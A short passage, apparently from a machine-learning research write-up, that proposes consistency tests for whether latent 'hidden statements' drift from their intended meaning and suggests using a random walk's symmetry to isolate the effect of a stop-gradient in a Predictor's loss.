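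Other proposed tests concern the hidden statements. Researchers would ask the same question in different words or languages, and compare answers about whether a claim is true with answers about whether someone made it. Inconsistent answers would show that a hidden statement has drifted from its intended meaning. None of these tests isolates the effect of the stop-gradient in the suggested loss. The random walk could help do that, because its symmetry means that correct forecasts at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1. One could train the Predictor with shared weights and then with separate ones, and measure how far each version's forecasts are from that sum.
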